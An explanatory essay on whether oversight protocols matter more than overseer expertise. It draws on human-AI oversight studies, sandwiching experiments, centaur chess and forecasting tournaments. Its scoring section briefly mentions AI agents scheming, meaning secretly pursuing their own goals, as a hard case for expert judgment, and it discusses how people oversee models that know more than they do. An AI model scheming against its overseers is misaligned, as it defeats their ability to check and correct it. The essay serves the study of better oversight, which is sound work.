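# Does oversight protocol design matter more than overseer expertise?

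## What does it mean for the protocol to matter more than the overseer?

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's outputs or actions and accept, correct or reject them. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many organisations rely on it as a last safeguard. Two obvious ways to improve it are to appoint more knowledgeable overseers and to give whoever does the job a better procedure.

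Suppose an AI system answers patients' questions about which medicines they can take together. A pharmacist with twenty years' experience reads one of the answers, thinks it sounds right, and approves it. A clerk with no training in pharmacy checks the same answer by following a fixed procedure. The clerk must first look up the two drugs and write down an answer. The screen then shows the passages the AI system found, followed by its verdict. If the clerk and the AI agree and a passage supports them, the clerk must release the answer; otherwise, the clerk must hold it. The pharmacist knows far more but has used very little of that knowledge, while the clerk cannot skip a step, so it isn't obvious which of them lets fewer wrong answers through.

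The *overseer* is the person, or sometimes the weaker AI model, that does the checking. In experiments where two models argue a case, the overseer is called the *judge*. A *protocol* is a fixed procedure for oversight that sets who sees what, in which order, with what help, and how the final decision is made. The clerk followed a protocol, while the pharmacist was doing *ad hoc oversight*, which means checking by whatever method the overseer chooses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, leaves open both who oversees and how decisions are made. Overseers can be experts in the subject or people with special training in monitoring AI, and the framework's template for documenting oversight allows decisions by "predefined rules or human judgment".

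Expertise also has two parts. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject that the AI's output is about, such as pharmacology. *Process skill* is skill at using tools, weighing evidence and judging probabilities in any subject. A *novice* lacks domain expertise but may have plenty of process skill. In practice, the two often occur together, which makes ad hoc oversight hard to use as a baseline. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the model and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated, and read the result superficially. So an expert without a protocol may well be following a decent procedure that nobody wrote down. A protocol that only records that procedure will help that expert little, but perhaps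 help a novice a lot.

The *capability gap* is how much better the model is at the task than the overseer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured one on a fact-checking task, where raters judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The fact-checking model got 87.7% right. Individual human raters, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking ability, averaged 75.1%, a gap of about 13 points. Taking the raters' majority vote on each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. Only the rule for reaching a decision had changed, and it closed more than two fifths of the gap, though it required five or six ratings per sentence instead of one. The paper also tested a fuller protocol, which accepts the model's rating where the model is confident and sends the remaining sentences to people, who see search results and quoted evidence but no verdict.

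*Overreliance*, the pharmacist's likely failing, is accepting AI output that is wrong. Its opposite, under-reliance, is rejecting output that is right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two baselines. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that the pair also does better than the AI alone. Synergy can be much harder to achieve. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled a larger set of experiments, found that people with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 of those comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. A protocol can therefore greatly improve overseers' performance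 even if their corrections still make the results less accurate than the model's own.

### Four cells and three claims

Cross the two factors and there are four situations: a novice working ad hoc, a novice with a protocol, an expert working ad hoc, and an expert with a protocol. Anyone who measures accuracy in all four, on the same task, can test three claims:

- protocols help on average;
- protocols help more than expertise does;
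- a novice with a protocol beats an expert without one.

The accuracies below are invented, and they include two grades of expert.

| Overseer | Ad hoc | With protocol | Gain from protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| Advanced student | 70% | 79% | 9 points |
| Leading specialist | 78% | 84% | 6 points |

The protocol helps both the novice and the specialist, by 10 points on average, yet the novice with the protocol still scores lower than the specialist without it, 74% to 78%. A researcher with these results could truthfully report that protocols help, but a hospital that replaced its specialists with clerks because of that report would get worse oversight.

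The second and third claims sound different, but in a complete table they are the same claim. Write NA and NP for the novice's accuracy ad hoc and with the protocol, and EA and EP for the expert's. The average gain from the protocol, minus the average gain from expertise, is

½[(NP − NA) + (EP − EA)] − ½[(EA − NA) + (EP − NP)] = NP − EA

Everything cancels except the novice with a protocol and the expert without one. In the invented numbers, expertise adds 18 points ad hoc and 10 points under the protocol, so 14 on average against the protocol's 10. The difference of 4 is exactly the distance between 78% and 74%. Someone who says that protocols matter more than expertise has already said that novices with a protocol beat experts without one, even if it sounds like a milder thing to say. (This does assume equal weights. An organisation whose overseers are nearly all specialists should care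 mostly about the 6 points.)

The two claims diverge when people compare gains from different parts of the table. Suppose one team tests the protocol on novices and finds a gain of 14 points. Another team compares novices with specialists, all using the protocol, and finds a gap of 10. Together, the results seem to favour the protocol, even though they come from the same table in which the specialist wins.

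The claim that the protocol matters more than the overseer also has no definite meaning unless it specifies how good the protocol is and how far apart the overseers are in expertise. If the advanced student replaces the expert in the comparison, the novice with the protocol does better, 74% to 70%. If the protocol is also replaced by a weak one that lifts novices by only 5 points, the student does better.

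*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the rare studies to test both expert and lay overseers with and without help, and it shows how much the comparison depends on who counts as an expert. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Without AI, the tutors got 69.6% right and the lay people 71.4%, a difference well within chance. Both scores are low, since answering "effective" every time would have scored 65%. With the AI's labels, highlighting and written reasoning, the tutors reached 72.9% and the lay people 76.8%.

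Novices with the aid thus beat experts without it by seven points. But these experts had no measurable edge over novices. Their average age was 22, and everyone in the study had just taken the same short training. The aid was also only an interface and included no decision rule. The AI was right on 80% of the items, so a rule of accepting every suggestion would have beaten the average of either group.

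### Why most studies fill half the table

Most experiments compare novices who have some aid with novices who don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found a similar pattern in research on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an AI's classification. At least 61.8% of those studies had lay participants, and 8.8% had domain experts. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) had already noted that many of the tasks require domain expertise but experts seldom take part. The main reason is presumably cost, since the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309 participants and few researchers could recruit that many experts.

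Other studies do test professionals, but their results can't reliably fill the missing cells, because the task, the AI and the scoring usually change along with the people. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. This might mean that knowledge and AI assistance reinforce each other, but it could equally be because crowd workers got different tasks or tried less hard.

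The protocol side of the table also has few studies. Of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues counted only 3 that assigned separate parts of the task to person and AI in advance. Studies in the ad hoc cell also often include part of a protocol. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least one experiment made participants commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, because researchers need that first answer to measure reliance. This is also the first step of the clerk's procedure, and it can reduce overreliance by itself. A study that requires it of everyone, including the control group, will therefore tend to understate what protocols add.

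### Scoring an overseer who knows less than the model

Filling in any cell requires a way to score the overseer's decisions. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. That is ultimately the right measure, but it is slow, and changes in harm are hard to trace to any one procedure. Experiments need an answer key, and the overseer can't supply it when the model can answer the questions better than the overseer can.

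The simplest solution is to use questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues had 1,918 sentences that high-quality raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Even with known answers, a single accuracy figure can be misleading. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, an overseer who approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors. A second overseer who catches 40 of the 50 errors but also rejects 60 good answers is 93% accurate. Most people would prefer the second overseer for checking drug interactions. It therefore helps to treat monitoring as signal detection, as Gaube and colleagues do, and to count the errors caught separately from the false alarms.

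Raees and Papangelis describe a more detailed scheme for yes-or-no decisions. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. If the person's first answer is right, the AI agrees and the person keeps that answer, the result gives no evidence about reliance. The stricter of the common scoring methods counts only the four combinations in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

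When no answer key exists, researchers can make one by planting errors. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and used an automated pipeline to insert one methodological flaw into each, typically changing about 2% of the text. This produced 1,858 pairs of original and flawed designs. AI models judged each pair twice, with the order of the designs swapped, and had to pick the sounder design both times. Guessing would score 25%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Human validators checked a sample of the pairs, and the researchers estimated from it that 86% of all the pairs were valid, so the answer key contains some errors.

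Planted flaws probably flatter the judge. The judge knows that one of two nearly identical texts is worse, and the difference between them points to the spot. The pipeline also discarded flaws that a reader could not detect from the text alone. An overseer at work gets a single document and no promise that anything is wrong with it. (Pulling the other way, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that their panel of models found easy.)

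Neither method quite reproduces the situation that worries AI safety researchers, in which people must supervise a model that knows more than they do and nobody has the correct answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed *sandwiching* as a way to rehearse it. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then works with the model and tries to reach the judgments the more capable group would have made. One of Cotra's examples was translation between English and French, with overseers who are fluent in one language and barely know the other.

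*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), which reports an early test of the idea, defines three roles. The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as people want. The experts only evaluate the result at the end, and until then the non-experts may not consult them or anything they have written. This ban is essential to the test because the overseers of a model that outperforms every human would have no expert to ask.

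Sandwiching works well for measuring how close a novice with a protocol can come to expert judgment. It is less suited to testing whether the novice can *beat* an expert, because the experts' answers are treated as correct and a novice can at best match them. Testing that requires a second group of experts who work without a set protocol, under ordinary time pressure, and are graded against the first group's answers.

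Practical versions also relax the design. Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of existing tests in place of experts, and excluded two of their ten participants because they had outscored the model unaided, which left no capability gap to study. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to non-experts who want a website built. Its protocol breaks the job into small choices, and the score is the share of preset requirements that the resulting specification meets. With one model, the score rose from 0.359 under free-form chat to 0.554 under the protocol. But a language model played the non-expert in most of the runs and another did most of the marking, so these figures are better evidence about the procedure than about people.

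The reliability of an expert key depends on how much the experts agree. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, two senior tutors labelled the praise with a kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and a learning scientist settled the disputes. Research judgments are harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Experts are likely to disagree on some questions of this kind even after a protocol has broken the task into smaller parts. An overseer who disagrees with the key on such a question loses the mark even if the overseer is right and the expert was wrong.

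## Did amateurs with a better procedure beat grandmasters at computer-assisted chess?

Every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so its outcome is clear. People have also long played chess with the help of programs stronger than they are, and one result from this kind of play has become the standard example of procedure beating expertise.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program, or *engine*, during the game. Freestyle chess later dropped the remaining restrictions, so a team may contain any number of people, engines and databases. Players call such a mixed team a *centaur*. In 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the first of eight freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS events, on ChessBase's online server. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move.

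According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 48 entrants played the qualifier, and a team called ZackS won it with 6 points out of 7. Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, and the leading computer teams joined for the main event. ZackS won that too, with 6.5 out of 8, again by a full point. In the final it beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5 to 1.5. Many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly on the team. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) named the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398, who used three ordinary computers.

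### How big was the gap?

Elo ratings turn the difference between two players into a forecast. If the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's, the player's expected share of the points (a draw counts as half) is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

Equal players expect half the points each. A player 200 points weaker expects 24% and one 400 points weaker expects 9%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Put Cramton, unaided, against a player rated 2500. The gap is 815, 10^(815/400) is about 109, and p is 1/110, or roughly 1%. US and international ratings come from different pools of games, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but an error of 100 points either way only moves the answer between 0.5% and 1.6%. (Researchers have also used Elo ratings to model how well weak overseers can check strong AI systems.)

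That 1% understates the amateurs' chances in the final, because both teams had engines. If both teams had just played the moves that similar engines recommended, the human ratings would have made no difference and the amateurs could have expected about half the points. It is still surprising that grandmasters choosing among engine moves did no better than two people who knew far less chess.

### How the winners chose a move

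Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). It went roughly like this:

1. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or from the moves on which the engines agreed.
2. They divided the candidates, so that Stephen analysed some lines and Cramton analysed others.
3. When either of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' assessments of it, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

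These steps took a lot of preparation. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they watched for the *horizon effect*, in which an engine misjudges a move because the consequences lie beyond its search depth. Stephen, a statistician by training, told ChessBase during the event that the main qualification for competing was having played over 10,000 engine games on the server.

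The third game, the only decisive one in the final, shows how these parts worked together. Dobrov had neutralised their preferred opening in the first game, so they switched to a backup that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game Stephen had found months earlier. By then they had more time on the clock than they had started with, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. At move 23, almost every engine's first choice was a quiet pawn move. They moved their queen instead, reasoning that Black's only sensible plan would require misplacing a piece, and won.

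That last decision relied on chess judgment, and it was a good one. The method also had limits. In very complicated positions they ran short of time, and in one quarter-final game they argued over a promising position, missed the best continuation and lost their advantage.

### Kasparov's conclusion

Five years later, in his *New York Review of Books* essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a "strong human + machine + inferior process". Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* reproduces the passage.

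One tournament is weak evidence that amateurs working with computers can beat a strong computer, which would be synergy. It is also weak evidence that a novice with a protocol outperforms an expert working ad hoc, and therefore that the protocol matters more than expertise. The claim about experts has a further problem, because nobody recorded what the grandmasters did between moves. Kasparov inferred from their loss that their process was inferior, so the loss can't also serve as independent evidence that process decided the result.

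The other entrants' results suggest that chess expertise still helped. Before the semi-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing combination. The only engine playing alone at that stage, Dieb Fritz, lost badly to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker machine. In one game, the engine's pawns became stuck on squares of the same colour as its bishop, restricting the bishop, and Kosyrev exchanged pieces until that weakness decided the game. ZackS was the exception among the amateurs. Konstantin Orfenov, for example, who had never faced a grandmaster and was using a PC borrowed from work, finished 27th out of 42.

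Luck could explain the final but probably not the whole run. In a later sample, about 54% of centaur games were draws. At that rate, a team would score at least 2.5 out of 4 against an equally strong opponent about 36% of the time. But ZackS had also won the qualifier and the main event outright. ChessBase later reported that Cramton, playing under another name, had reached the final of the eighth and last PAL/CSS event.

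### Process skill, or a protocol?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides a much broader test, following the same 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. In ordinary chess, an extra 183 Elo points (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In 905 centaur games, a higher rating had no detectable effect on a player's wins and reduced losses only slightly. The opponent's rating still had a small effect, with a coefficient about a tenth as large as in ordinary chess.

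Skill at working with engines did matter. A player who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of past results in centaur games was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Predicting results from earlier results is somewhat circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also measured skill by the number of different engines a player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The researchers traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten of the 12 had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating, averaging a modest 1,994.

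This is better evidence than the 2005 final, though players chose which events to enter and nobody assigned them a method. The strongest players also gradually stopped entering centaur events, where the average rating fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2005 to 2008 data alone, before most of that decline, so the departures are less likely to explain the result.

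The study supports the value of process skill, which is different from the value of a protocol. Cramton and Stephen had a routine, but they still used their own judgment to choose candidate moves, compare engines and make the final decision. There is no reason to expect that another pair of amateurs who had never studied how Shredder and Fritz differ would beat Dobrov by following the three steps above. The winners were weak chess players by the tournament's standards, though not complete novices, and they were probably among the most experienced people there at running engines.

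### Did people add anything to the engines?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tested the other half of Kasparov's formula by comparing freestyle play with engines playing alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS events and from computer-only competitions. Each data point covered at least 100 moves. He measured how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, how much value they lost on average by Stockfish's evaluation, and the same loss scaled to how lopsided the position was.

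The main comparison was between 850 freestyle performances and 849 engine performances from the same years. If people added nothing, freestyle performances should take about half the top places. Ranked by matching moves, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by the two error measures, they took slightly less than half.

The answer depends on the measure, because a team can agree with Stockfish more often than an engine does and still lose more on the moves where it disagrees. The time limits were also unequal. Many of the best engine performances on the error measures came from matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds a move. Regan's Stockfish analysis replaced an earlier one that used Rybka 3, because many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka and might have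 matched its moves for that reason. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players had, but Regan argued that it could still compare overall quality. On balance, the results suggest that people added something between 2005 and 2008, but they can't show whether grandmasters or amateurs contributed more, because they don't separate the two.

### What happened as the engines improved

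In 2005 the capability gap between humans and engines was still small. Kasparov had drawn matches against two leading programs two years earlier, but the gap soon widened. The engines in Krakowski and colleagues' sample had an average rating of 3,155, compared with about 1,800 for the people using them. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but by the Elo formula, a player rated 1,800 would be expected to score about one point in 2,400 games against such an engine.

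Machines' results in freestyle tournaments improved unevenly. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reported that a team driven by Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the second PAL/CSS event. The year before, two versions of Hydra had failed to reach the quarter-finals, one playing without human help and the other newly installed and not fully tested. In the sixth event, a 32-processor machine running Rybka by itself finished first in the qualifier, Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It finished sixth in the final. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won with the help of Iweta Rajlich, an international master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Within days of Kasparov's essay, Chow objected in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (2010) that the human contribution kept shrinking and that the famous tournament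 had taken place two years before Rybka came to dominate computer chess. In 2017 an engine won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament in which the best centaur finished third.

Comparing several engines, as Cramton and Stephen did in 2005, apparently still helps. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, describes the human's main job in centaur chess as deciding which program to trust when programs disagreed. That job matters again because today's engines work on quite different principles, but a program now does it. Researchers combined up to ten systems, starting from DeepMind's AlphaZero, so that another could take over when one got stuck, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

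Correspondence chess gave people their best chance to keep contributing, because players may use engines and can spend days on a move. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how a person could still outdo the software a few years earlier. In one game, the top choice of the engines of the time won a pawn but led to a dead draw, while Edwards found a move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for them to evaluate. By the world final, engines based on neural networks had arrived. Edwards spent 37 moves there manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn, but had to settle for a draw because the rest of the plan would have broken the limit of 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

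That final ran from 2020 to 2022. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) says that player seems to have forfeited nearly all of those 13. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, four had a winner, and The Spectator counts only one of the four as an ordinary win. Edwards took the title with two wins, one against the player who forfeited and the other after an opponent apparently entered a move incorrectly.

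Evidence from players' forums is less reliable but supports the same conclusion. *Chess is a Draw* (Blass, 2024) quotes a correspondence player who wrote in May 2024 that every game in the world final then under way was a draw, except those of a player who had died.

People could still be improving play slightly despite so many draws, because players get no extra credit for playing better than a draw requires. But neither chess knowledge nor skill with engines now separates the leading players much. By November 2025 the International Correspondence Chess Federation was trying a tournament with imposed, unbalanced openings, according to players in a forum thread begun by Uski, *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025). One entrant was looking forward to most games having a winner.

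## What do forecasting tournaments show about teams, training and experts?

The chess players chose their own methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people who chose it. Forecasting researchers have avoided this problem by assigning people to methods at random. In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate how likely various events are, such as a leader losing office or the oil price passing some level, and the organisers score the estimates against what happened. A novice can therefore outscore an expert, which a sandwiching experiment doesn't allow.

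An overseer who accepts or rejects an AI's answer judges how likely it is to be right, given incomplete evidence. Tournament forecasters made a similar judgment, though most had no AI answer to check and so weren't doing oversight.

The best data come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for questions about world politics and economics. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments with them while it competed.

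### Scoring a probability

The tournament used the *Brier score*. For each possible outcome, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the sum. Suppose a forecaster says that an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if it doesn't, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

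Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. On yes-or-no questions, many researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score, so always saying 50% scores 0.25. The Good Judgment Project counted both terms.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98), but a worse 0.6 for saying 100%.

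A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means that the forecasts for events that happen differ from the forecasts for events that don't. An overseer who rates every answer from a 95%-accurate model as 95% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the ratings don't help find the errors.

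### What training and teamwork added

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment from the tournament's first year. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups, one for each combination of three training conditions and three ways of working. Some volunteers had no training. Others learned to imagine a wider range of scenarios. The rest took a module on probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or joined teams of up to 25 who shared information and argued on a website.

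The second year kept only the probability training and the contrast between working alone and working in a team. These are the average Brier scores for that year, according to when in the life of a question people made their forecasts:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
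| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score by 0.03 for people working alone and by 0.04 for teams. Teamwork lowered it by 0.07 without training and 0.08 with it. Together they reduced the score by more than a quarter, from 0.39 to 0.28. Both effects remained when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early and how often people forecast. The teamwork figures include the effect of some training, because team members had extra instruction in explaining their forecasts and criticising one another constructively.

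In the first year, people who only saw others' forecasts did better than people who saw none, but worse than people in teams, who could also talk to each other. Within teams, members who commented more also tended to forecast more accurately.

The training occasionally made forecasts worse. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started from the historical rate, about 20% for a period of that length, and lowered it as weeks passed without a fatal clash. In December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, which counted. Trained teams had a worse average score on that question (1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored) than untrained people working alone (1.31). A single surprise is weak evidence about whether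 starting from historical rates is a good habit, but it illustrates how the habit can hurt accuracy when an unlikely event happens.

The project kept testing its training until 2015. Among people working alone, probability training improved Brier scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Trained people didn't spend noticeably more time on the task. In the fourth year they reported 3.7 hours a week, compared with 4.1 for untrained people.

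In the third year, the designers added a unit on political science, covering topics such as the main political players and the influence of international institutions. This allowed a comparison between a little domain knowledge and a little process skill. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in their forecasts. Using the probability principles, especially looking for comparable past events, was associated with greater accuracy, but using the political principles was not. However, forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and one unit of a course lasting under an hour is too little training to make someone a specialist.

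Political knowledge did matter elsewhere in the project's data. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 participants over the first two years and found that those who knew more about politics forecast better, as did those with higher cognitive ability and more open-minded habits of thought. The other participants were not complete novices either, since everyone had a degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, and all had taken about two hours of tests to get in.

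This kind of training falls between improving the overseer and improving the protocol. It changes the person, and the forecasters were free to ignore what they had learned. But the probability module taught a procedure, not subject matter, so its success mainly shows that people can learn a useful procedure in under an hour. Teamwork is closer to a protocol, since the organisers decided who could see and discuss what.

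### Selecting the best forecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 conditions, which also included prediction markets, and put these 60 *superforecasters* into five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues call this step *tracking* and present it alongside training and teamwork as one of three ways to improve accuracy. Tracking selects people, so its effect counts as an effect of the overseer rather than the protocol. However, it selects them for forecasting skill, not for knowledge of any particular subject.

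Averaged over the three periods in the table, training and teamwork together lowered the score by 0.09, and moving from trained teams to superforecasters lowered it by a further 0.11. Choosing the right people therefore helped about as much as training and teamwork combined. Luck doesn't explain the superforecasters' results, because lucky forecasters should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters didn't.

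Some of the 0.11 may still be due to the protocol. All 60 superforecasters were put in elite teams, so we don't know how they would have done alone or among ordinary forecasters. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. A protocol could require everyone to revisit their forecasts that often, but the experiment didn't test whether people who had to be told to do so would benefit as much.

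Forecasts can go wrong through bias (a consistent lean in one direction), noise (scatter unrelated to the evidence) or lack of information. According to the BIN model, published in 2021 and named after these three components, reduced noise accounted for more of the superforecasters' advantage than reduced bias or better use of information. This is encouraging for protocols, because averaging several judgments or making everyone take the same steps can remove noise even when the judges know little about the subject. Missing information, however, has to come from someone who has it or can find it.

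### Pooling the forecasts

The Good Judgment Project combined its volunteers' forecasts before submitting them to IARPA. The combining rule is a protocol in the strict sense, because no forecaster can depart from it. According to Mellers and colleagues, the best rule gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and then *extremized* the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%.

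A common way to extremize an average forecast is to convert the probability into odds and raise the odds to a power. For example, a forecast of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Squaring that gives 5.44, which is a probability of 84%. The rationale is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so their average is more cautious than the combined evidence would justify. There is much less reason to extremize if the forecasters all have the same evidence. Moving the forecast from 70% to 84% improves the Brier score only if the events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

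The project's best rules put the forecast on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts, as *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports.

Small details of the pooling method matter too. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised comparison of two *prediction markets*, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In one, a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers traded with each other. In the other, a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule set a price at which anyone could trade at any time. The market with the formula was more accurate in a test with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Because forecasters were assigned at random, better traders are unlikely to explain the difference.

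### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013, *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret material. People have often cited this as proof that talented generalists beat experts, even those with classified information.

The usual source for the claim is a study by Seth Goldstein, the programme's manager at IARPA, and colleagues. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, while the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market scored 0.23. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, calculate the improvement as 34.7%. They add that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so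 his figure may have come from earlier data.

However, the study compared two groups whose forecasts were combined in different ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the consultancy Arb Research, examines how this affects the claim. The 0.15 came from an algorithm that weighted forecasters partly by their track records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It covered all the project's survey forecasters, who were mostly ordinary volunteers and included only a small minority of superforecasters. The analysts' 0.23 came from prediction market prices. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

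So volunteers came out behind the analysts, level with them or well ahead of them, depending on the rule that combined their forecasts. This is stronger evidence for the importance of protocols than for the superiority of generalists. What it lacks is the analysts' score under the winning rule, which Arb expects would have closed much of the gap. (Goldstein and colleagues chose that rule after seeing how it did, although several other methods came within 2% of it.)

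One later comparison suggests that better forecasters can make up for a less sophisticated protocol. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the weighted algorithm applied to the whole crowd. In the four-cell table, this is roughly a tie between ordinary forecasters under a good protocol and selected forecasters under a less sophisticated one, which would mean that neither factor matters more. But the whole crowd included the superforecasters, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods were equally accurate.

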